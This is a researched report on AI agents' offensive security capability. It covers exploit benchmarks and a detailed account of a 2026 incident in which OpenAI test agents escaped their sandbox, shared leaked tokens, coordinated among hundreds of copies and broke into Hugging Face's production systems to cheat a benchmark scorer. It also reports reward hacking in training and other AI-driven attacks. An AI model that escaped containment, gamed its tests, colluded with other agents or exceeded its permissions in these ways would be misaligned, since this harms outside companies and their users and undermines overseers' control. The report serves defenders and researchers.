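In November 2024, Google reported that Big Sleep, an agent built by its Project Zero and DeepMind teams, had found an exploitable memory flaw in the SQLite database before the faulty code reached an official release. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws automatically. *AI Pentesting Agents* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the competing systems found 18 real vulnerabilities.

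In *CyberGym* (2025), agents searched 431 open-source projects without being told what to look for and found 25 zero-days. That was good evidence that agents could find unknown flaws, though 25 was a small number for so many projects. Around the same time, the success rate on "apprentice" tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) rose from roughly 10% to 50% in two years, according to tests of more than 30 systems cited in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026).

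### CVE-Bench and CyberGym

CVE-Bench contains 40 web applications with known flaws. An agent passes a task if it achieves any of eight results, such as reading protected files or gaining higher privileges. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that OpenAI used 34 of the applications and gave its models neither the source code nor a description of the flaw. Artifactory and Nexus are also web applications, so CVE-Bench is probably the public benchmark most relevant to repository servers. But by September 2026 OpenAI had stopped using it because models scored too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

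CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 flaws from real projects. The agent receives a description of a flaw and the code from before the fix, and must write an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. In 2025, agents mainly solved the simpler tasks, which needed short inputs and few steps. By June 2026, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, scored 85.6%, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*.

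The small gaps between these scores mean little. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated. CyberGym also gives the agent a description of the flaw, so a high score is not evidence that the agent would have found it by itself. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a newer benchmark, covers the whole process from discovering a flaw to writing a patch.

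### ExploitGym

ExploitGym tests the step after CyberGym. It gives the agent an input that triggers a real flaw, and the agent must turn that input into an exploit that runs code. The original version has 898 tasks, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each target holds a secret that the agent can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. A second AI agent then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw, because the first agent could otherwise pass by exploiting an easier one.

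In the first published results, each agent had one attempt at each task, with a two-hour limit. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. GPT-5.4 came third with 54. Later scores are higher, but the test conditions changed too.

| Model | Source | Conditions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Wang and colleagues | Two hours | 13.4% |
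| Claude Mythos Preview | Wang and colleagues | Two hours | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Neowin | Not given | 25.95% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Neowin | Not given | 39.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | OpenAI | Not given | 28.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI | Not given | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | No time limit | 30.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | No time limit | 42.4% |

GPT-5.5's second score is nearly double its first, so a difference of ten points between two models could come from the test set-up. The comparison between Astra and Sol is more reliable because OpenAI tested both without a time limit.

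Extra time helps the strongest models. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, even when it had six hours. Persistence also matters. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6, and often stopped early after concluding that the flaw was not exploitable.

Agents also found flaws that nobody had pointed out to them. Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them it used a flaw other than the intended one. GPT-5.5 did this 90 times. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. Occasionally it gave up on the intended flaw and searched the program for another. These cases don't count towards the score, though they would be just as useful to an attacker. Some of the substitute flaws may already have been public.

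The standard scores come from programs with common protections turned off, such as the random placement of code and data in memory. When the researchers turned the protections on and repeated the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview succeeded in 45 of 157 and GPT-5.5 in 21 of 120. These protections make memory errors harder to exploit, but they do nothing about mistakes in a program's rules, such as the one in Artifactory's token-refresh function.

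### How many ExploitGym tasks have a solution

Not every flaw allows an attacker to run code, so some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, despite many attempts. This does not prove that these 198 tasks are impossible, since a later model may solve some of them.

The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that they expected 60–70% of the flaws to allow code execution with protections off. OpenAI's figure implies that its models had solved 700 tasks, or 78%, at least once. Either the estimate was too low, or OpenAI's count includes solutions that used another flaw or found the answer elsewhere. Either way, the highest possible score is well below 100%, so Astra's 42.4% is more impressive than it looks.

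When a task is impossible to solve as intended, a persistent agent may look for a way around it. In a test at OpenAI, the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

### The Mythos evidence on exploitation

Anthropic's own figures show the largest jump. Its older model, Opus 4.6, found flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, which Mozilla then fixed. When Anthropic asked its models to write exploits for these flaws, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

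flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* objects that nearly all of these successes relied on the same two flaws. Without those two, the rate of full code execution fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, and the post argues that this makes Mythos Preview indistinguishable from the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first point is fair, since 181 exploits sounds like far more variety than there was. The second is wrong. According to *Firefox 147*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview still achieved at least partial success in 85.2% of attempts after the two flaws were gone, against 12.0% for Sonnet 4.6.

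ExploitBench, an outside benchmark, supports the claim of a large gain. It has 41 V8 flaws and awards up to 16 points for each, depending on how far the agent gets. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the flaws to run code, while GPT-5.5 did so with two. People occasionally gave Mythos Preview hints, but without them its average score fell only from 9.90 to 9.55.

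Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics who saw no difference between the two models relied on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview or on benchmarks that were nearly saturated. The jump in exploitation therefore seems real, but its size is uncertain enough to matter to defenders.

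### The less certain gain in discovery

No comparable index exists for discovery, because every public benchmark that measures it is saturated. Epoch AI instead looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 large organisations published. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above in May. The rise began when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software.

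Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in free use of the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much running them. The security company AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic presented as examples. But recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large project. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* includes the reply that AISLE's models rediscovered a simple flaw in the FreeBSD operating system but not a harder one in OpenBSD. The reply also cites an experiment by the company Semgrep in which even leading models failed without hints.

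The curl project, which makes a widely used data-transfer tool, had already checked its code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in the code and reported four false ones. The lead maintainer wrote that he saw "no evidence" that it found more than earlier tools had. However, curl is a single, unusually well-checked project, so there may have been little left to find. Mozilla, which had free access to the model through Glasswing, considered it as good as elite security researchers, though it found no new types of flaw.

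Anthropic's private OSS-Fuzz test comes closest to a direct comparison. The agent has to find a flaw in an open-source program and at least make it crash. Mythos 5 did this in 80% of cases, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. The improvement is clear but much smaller than in the Firefox test.

Mythos Preview may help defenders most by making fewer false reports. An agent that can write a working exploit can confirm its own finding before a person reads it. Cloudflare and the curl maintainers both noticed few false alarms. Testing a flaw with an exploit works well for many repository flaws, because the agent can see whether the server releases the protected file. It works less well when the agent has misunderstood what the server is supposed to allow.

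### Tests on current software

Old flaws are a weak test of discovery if the model saw them in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI found it relying on recalled flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a V8 flaw it recalled from 2024. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws published between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 39.0% on this test, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits.

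Memory of old flaws is probably not the only reason for the drop from 100% to 39.0%. The original benchmark combines the results of five attempts and gives credit for partial progress, while the new one tests whether the agent can run code, which some of the new flaws may not allow. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test, which it could not have remembered from published reports.

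The security company Irregular tests models on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* groups these tests by predicted difficulty.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Both models did slightly better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones, which suggests that people are not good at predicting what an AI agent will find difficult. Even a low score can be serious because, as Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* points out, each solved challenge is a successful break-in to a commonly used system. One of Astra's zero-days let a person with no login read and change any data in a widely used cloud database.

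Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's experts saw Astra break a hardened browser and a hardened kernel. The companies may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI also gave Astra dozens of hours and up to 64 subagents, so its result is better evidence of what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

AISI's tests include whole simulated networks, in which an agent has to complete a long series of steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved significantly on these. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of the networks, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

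In an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and reported that it was better at finding vulnerabilities and less likely to escape from sandboxes (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

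### Why a small chance of success can be enough

Most benchmarks report how often an agent succeeds in one attempt, but an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. Suppose a chain of exploits works in 0.8% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.992^500, or about 1.8%, so the attacker has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

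In the first ExploitGym tests, an attempt with GPT-5.5 cost $34.55 on average, so 500 similar attempts would cost about $17,000. A criminal group or a government could easily afford that, though it is a lot for a hobbyist.

A calculation like the one above can greatly overstate an attacker's chances, because real attempts are not independent. Copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, and if the target has no exploitable flaw, every attempt will fail. On SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, it would have solved about 96% within four, but it kept failing at the same tasks.

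Using different models reduces this problem. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved 56 tasks that no other model solved, and GPT-5.5 solved 26 such tasks. All runs combined, including some longer than two hours, solved 239 tasks, while the best single model solved 157 in two hours.

Sharing results can raise agents' chance of success much further, even if no agent becomes more skilled. Suppose the 0.8% chain consists of three steps, each with a 20% chance of success (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). An agent working alone has to complete all three in one attempt, so a success takes 125 attempts on average. If each agent can instead start from the last step that an earlier agent completed, the average falls to 13, and the chance of finishing the chain within 30 attempts rises from about 21% to about 97%.

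The sharing calculation assumes that the attempts happen one after another and that the saved results remain valid. Both were largely true at OpenAI, where agents left credentials and working methods on the Artifactory server for later agents to use. A defender can force the next agent to start again by replacing stolen credentials and deleting whatever the agents have stored. This does not help if the agents keep their notes somewhere the defender cannot reach.

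### Scores with the safeguards off

Developers usually run these tests without the filters that protect their public products, to measure the most a model can do. Ordinary customers can do much less with the models. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on, the filters blocked every GPT-5.5 exploit attempt made with the usual prompt, 88.2% of them before the agent had used any tools. OpenAI launched Astra with restrictions that make it refuse to write demonstration exploits, and planned to give security teams broader access later.

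The unrestricted scores are therefore a poor guide to what a random user could do with a public model, but a better one to the risk from agents inside an AI company or from someone who gets past the filters. The agents that attacked Artifactory were running in tests with those filters off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company believes, based on later tests, that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. That may be right, but the machines where the agents were working did not have those safeguards.

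## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems, although nobody had told them to attack the company. They escaped OpenAI's test environment through flaws in an Artifactory server, then got into Hugging Face using leaked user tokens and flaws in its dataset viewer.

OpenAI ran the vulnerable Artifactory server on its own research network, separately from JFrog's cloud service, but some press reports have mixed up the two steps and placed the server at Hugging Face. Short summaries make this mistake easy. The agents used several flaws at each company, but *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions only one unknown vulnerability, which the AI used to reach Hugging Face's servers.

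### The test

OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which an agent has to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could also use in a version with more safeguards. The other was an internal research model of similar scale, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI (2026) called the research model a "pre-release model" when it announced the incident on 21 July, but said a week later that it was a prototype the company had never meant to release.

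Both models ran without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in OpenAI's public products. This is normal for such a test, but safety then depends almost entirely on the sandbox.

The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could install packages through the self-hosted Artifactory server, which did.

### The first break-outs

The problems began during training, two months before the intrusion. OpenAI started training an experimental model on 7 May, and an agent made the first failed attempt to get out through Artifactory the next day. Willison (2026) reconstructs these dates from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

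Agents first relayed a request to the internet through Artifactory on 26 May. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed that agents were getting internet access they weren't allowed to have. On 11 June the company began training the persistent research model. According to Willison, this model also had access to Artifactory and could benefit from what earlier agents had left there.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym obtained administrator rights on the server through the token-refresh flaw. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something in the research network was scanning for open services. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

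The agents kept their administrator rights for another week. Late on 4 July, their traffic overloaded the server and it went down. Responders investigated on 5 July and found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and plugins that could run commands. They took the server offline and had a rebuilt one running early on 6 July. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog that day and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

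The rebuild closed the paths that OpenAI knew about, but the agents found others. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, no more than about a day after the tests resumed, they reached the public bug tracker of Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser.

On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine containing its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory instead.

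### Fourteen leaked tokens

On 10 July an agent found 14 valid Hugging Face tokens, which work like passwords for programs, in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The agent confirmed that the tokens gave write access to the platform, then shared them with other agents.

Hugging Face's servers accepted the tokens because they were genuine. Using them required no software flaw, so the only way to stop it was to revoke the tokens rather than patch the software.

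The tokens, which users had exposed in public, gave the agents the rights of ordinary users, including uploading datasets, but no access to Hugging Face's internal systems. To get further, the agents uploaded malicious datasets that made a private worker machine reveal Hugging Face's own production credentials, which were much more powerful. Press accounts that mention "stolen credentials" often combine the users' tokens with these production credentials.

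The agents may not have needed the leaked tokens, since anyone can open an account on Hugging Face, but the tokens at least spared them from having to register. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents were also trying to create accounts that day.

Agents at OpenAI had used leaked tokens before the July intrusion. On 13 May, one used an exposed Hugging Face token to look for a missing file. On 26 May, others found six exposed tokens and used one to set up a small relay application on Hugging Face. These agents had filtered web access as part of their work, so they did not need to break out to reach Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July intrusion, but it shows that the agents regularly tried credentials they came across.

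They did the same with other services in July. OpenAI counted four accounts on four services that agents entered with exposed credentials as part of the incident. The agents used one account as a relay and another to store data, and they only read from the other two.

### From one worker to whole clusters

The agents needed a machine to work from, so on 9 July they took over a CyberGym application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. The application was open to the internet. Modal has confirmed that the agents did not break out of the customer's container into Modal's platform.

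On Saturday 11 July, the agents extracted a Hugging Face worker's secrets, and that afternoon they ran their first command on a worker. They then installed a small program on the workers to fetch new commands every few seconds. By the end of the weekend they had run code on 41 workers.

The workers belonged to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run containers under central control. Late on 11 July, an agent used one worker's credentials to read a secret belonging to the system that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, which let it list about 54 destinations. Early on 12 July, agents started a container in another cluster with access to the underlying machine's files. They had gone from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

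That evening they connected the Modal machine to Hugging Face's VPN, the private network its staff use. This got them past a restriction that blocked outsiders from the company's source code. In the first hour of 13 July they downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, dates the last action the company recovered to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Hugging Face's security team had detected the intrusion and shut the agents out, but the attack was already weakening. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators they had identified.

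### What 17,600 actions means

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions from logs on the machine the agents used as a base. noze gives the number for each day.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Moving into Hugging Face's clusters and network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
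| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, keeping access and cleaning up |

The total is a poor measure of activity inside Hugging Face because about 4,900 of the actions date from 9 and 10 July, before any worker's secrets were exposed. But the logs cover only what Hugging Face could recover, so they may omit much of what the agents did from elsewhere.

Wijk and colleagues, who had access to OpenAI's records, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files through the repository server and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. Hugging Face described the attacker as a single autonomous agent system, which is probably how it looked from outside.

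### What the agents reached and what they left alone

Besides the source code, the agents took credentials for Hugging Face's VPN, cloud accounts, databases and internal messaging service. They also accessed users' private data, which Hugging Face was still assessing when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI later confirmed that agents had read rows from private datasets and downloaded private files, including a 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's account. The agents put some of this data in public Hugging Face repositories to pass it on, and encrypted at least one of the files first.

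Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It also checked its container images and published packages and found them clean.

The agents came close to the company's software supply chain. On 13 July they made a change in a private source repository, opened a draft request to merge it, and triggered the automated build system, which ran code that contacted an outside server. The change never reached a release. This access would have been very valuable to an attacker who wanted to harm Hugging Face's users, so downstream users were probably spared partly because the agents had a different goal.

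### How OpenAI discovered its own role

Hugging Face did not know whose models were behind the attack when it published its notice on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, agents in at least two test runs attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. Between them, they adapted a public exploit for a known Linux flaw to escape from an Artifactory container, gained control of a cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not consider this attack part of the Hugging Face intrusion, but it set off the alert that led to the intrusion's discovery. At 17:34 UTC, an agent solved its assigned challenge with a genuine exploit, and responders began stopping the tests three minutes later.

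While investigating on 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them after the intrusion into its systems, and that it had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its role the following day.

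The two sides in a later lawsuit give different accounts of how OpenAI learned of the attack. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI's announcement credited its own security team with discovering the activity. OpenAI found the break-in on its own network and the stolen credentials, but it needed Hugging Face's reply to connect them to the attack. By then, a week had passed since the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face.

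### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's announcement, the agents were trying to cheat on their test by getting solutions from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face reached a similar conclusion from its own logs. In a passage quoted on Schneier on Security, it explains that the agent had inferred that the site might host ExploitGym's models, datasets and reference solutions. The benchmark's maintainers were not involved in running the test.

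Many of the agents had a strong incentive to cheat because their tasks may have been impossible. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents wanted to cheat, but disagree about what the agents hoped to find. They say the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it. Each task's answer was a secret value on the target machine, and within hours of starting to cooperate, the agents had worked out how to calculate these values. But they expected the scoring system to check their logs and reject answers obtained the wrong way, so they hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would help.

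This explanation fits the later stages of the attack better, since an agent that can already calculate its answer has little reason to steal it. Wijk and colleagues also had access to over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But some agents probably started out looking for solutions. On 8 July, before they had any stolen credentials, they were asking one another for public test material on Hugging Face.

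The agents also wrongly thought that the scorer checked how they had obtained the answer, so much of the effort behind the attack went into evading a check that did not exist. They took over much of Hugging Face's infrastructure, but Wijk and colleagues found that interest in the attack fell partly because it had produced nothing useful for fooling the scorer. OpenAI's technical report is therefore too generous in saying that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives.

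### Whether the agents knew it was wrong

Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. It quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His description is fair, as the agents showed no sign of trying to cause damage.

The investigation published a month later contradicted Fortune's own claim. It found that the agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents. Of the 533 agents active in the shared discussions as the attack gained momentum, over 90% quickly took part.

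That percentage would be a misleading estimate of how OpenAI's agents behave in general. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never found the others. Those that did were usually already looking for a way to cheat. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total.

### How training encouraged it

OpenAI trained these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, including cheating that nobody notices.

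OpenAI found such cases when it reviewed old training runs. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no option for this. It discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used that to change the time and received a reward.

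The second case resembles the July intrusion on a smaller scale. The agent could not do the task with the tools provided, so it broke into the surrounding system. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model. The model had also trained during the weeks when agents could get out through Artifactory, so it may have learned that it could use the server for more than getting packages.

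OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew in other agents. The combination may have been unusual, but the individual factors were not. OpenAI admits that it is hard to ensure every training problem can be solved as intended. According to California's complaint, as Stanciuc reports, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Most of these cases were presumably much less serious, since OpenAI wrote on 28 July that it had found nothing else of the same severity or scale, but their number makes it hard to regard the underlying behaviour as rare.

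### What the case shows about capability

The intrusion is strong evidence that AI agents can carry out a long attack on real systems without human direction. The agents found previously unknown flaws at two companies, combined them with leaked credentials, and moved through several clusters over a weekend, whereas benchmarks mostly test one step at a time. OpenAI calls the intrusion the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation.

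OpenAI also goes too far in concluding that agents can attack "hardened production environments". Hugging Face's dataset workers were in production, but they kept powerful credentials in the same process that opened strangers' files, and they evaluated untrusted templates without Jinja2's restricted mode. A better-protected service would have been harder to break into, but we can't tell from this case how much harder.

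OpenAI also says in its announcement that the incident shows models can find new attack paths without access to source code. This is doubtful for the most important step, because the agents had read the workers' source code before they ran their first command on the workers.

The case also doesn't show what a customer could do with one of OpenAI's public products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production instructions and tools could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. If that reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would still have attacked. Seven agents could have helped one another far less, but a single agent found the first way into a Hugging Face worker.

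Few attackers have the computing power to run tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI also let some of its agents reason for far longer than its public products allow, and agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the others. But a smaller attacker could choose a target deliberately and would not waste effort on fooling a scorer.

The agents also faced little resistance at OpenAI for most of this period. Staff saw signs of trouble on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued or resumed within days. After the July outage, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the agents had been cooperating. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The intrusion is therefore weak evidence that agents can defeat a defender who is trying to stop them.

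The research model found most of the new methods and carried out the main attack. GPT-5.6 Sol agents mostly did smaller tasks, such as checking leaked tokens and reading a few private rows. One of them reproduced the template exploit and ran code on a worker, but Hugging Face's permissions stopped it from listing more of the cluster or reading its secrets. Even with reduced safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, seems to have been better at repeating the attack than at inventing it.

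### Who is responsible

The legal position would be fairly simple if a person had broken into Hugging Face this way, but the security expert Bruce Schneier asked how US computer-crime law applies when an AI agent does it. The main federal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI intended to run a hacking test, but not to hack Hugging Face. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) found that existing law may offer no clear answer, and that lawmakers and legal experts were also considering consumer-protection rules and new federal laws.

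California law may be less favourable to OpenAI. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the company in San Francisco, arguing that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars companies from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

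Removing that defence does not settle the case. The state's computer-crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes someone else to do so. The plaintiffs can cite the alerts in May and June as evidence that OpenAI knew its agents were breaking out, but OpenAI can answer that nobody there knew about the attack on Hugging Face until it was over. The law on autonomous AI also refers to harm to the plaintiff, and the agents hacked Hugging Face, not the nonprofit. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

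On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation with a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, citing "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He argues that testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large, and that OpenAI misled people about its testing. Neither claim depends on treating OpenAI as a hacker. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, take away the profits from them and impose fines of $2,500 per violation.

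OpenAI told Boone that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about the state's choice of defendant, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that the attack was foreseeable, because a problem every lab knows about is easier to foresee.

Members of Congress proposed a different remedy two days after OpenAI's announcement. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies.

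Such a switch would not have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test but saw no need to. It might have helped more in late July. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym on 19 July and reported that all work with the research model's family had ended by 23 July. It then found another version of the model still running and shut it down on 29 July.

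## Other attacks on the supply chain by or with AI

Outside the OpenAI incident, the known attacks differ mainly in who chose the target. Criminals developed a zero-day exploit with AI, and an unidentified person used an AI agent to publish malicious models. In two other cases, testers gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and the model attacked outsiders without being told to. Only the criminals' exploit relied on a zero-day. The other attacks mostly used features open to anyone, such as publishing a package or proposing a change to someone's code.

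### A login flaw that criminals exploited with AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The exploit, a Python script, bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering systems through a web browser. Several criminals were planning to use it against many targets at once.

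The tool's developer had hard-coded an assumption of trust, and the script used this exception to skip the second proof. The tool was not an artifact repository, but its flaw resembles several in Artifactory and is just as hard for a fuzzer to find. Google argues that language models are good at finding these flaws because they can compare what the developer meant to enforce with the exceptions in the code.

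Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker and wrote on 11 May that its discovery "may have prevented" the planned attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' errors probably interfered with the exploit, so the plan might have failed anyway.

Google has "high confidence" that a language model helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit. It based this conclusion on the script, which contained many explanatory notes, detailed help menus and an invented severity score, all in a textbook style typical of language models. Google does not think the criminals used its own model, Gemini.

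This is good evidence that a model wrote much of the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. The script could have looked the same if a person had found the flaw and asked a model to write the exploit. The type of flaw fits Google's explanation, but people were finding such flaws long before language models could.

### The agent that robbed its operator

On 24 November 2026, an account uploaded a fake version of the language model Llama 3.2 to Hugging Face, and JFrog reported on the account the same day in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. According to ThreatRoundup, the files contained a program for stealing credentials instead of weights. The program could run if a user turned on `trust_remote_code`, opened the pickle files without restrictions or loaded the chat template in software without Jinja2's restricted mode.

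Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had made it. It was designed to send stolen data to a Hugging Face repository, so it published its operator's OpenAI key, database password and task list. From this data, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model. The leak also showed that the agent was running a phishing server.

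JFrog's evidence for AI's role is much stronger than Google's because it came from the agent's working environment. But JFrog did not identify the person directing the agent, so it is unclear how much of the plan was that person's idea.

The same account then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a loader would handle them. Five hours after the first model, it published another with no weights. A pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The code searched for the settings of what looks like one particular model-serving system, which suggests that the operator had a specific target. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no stolen data from a real victim.

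### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

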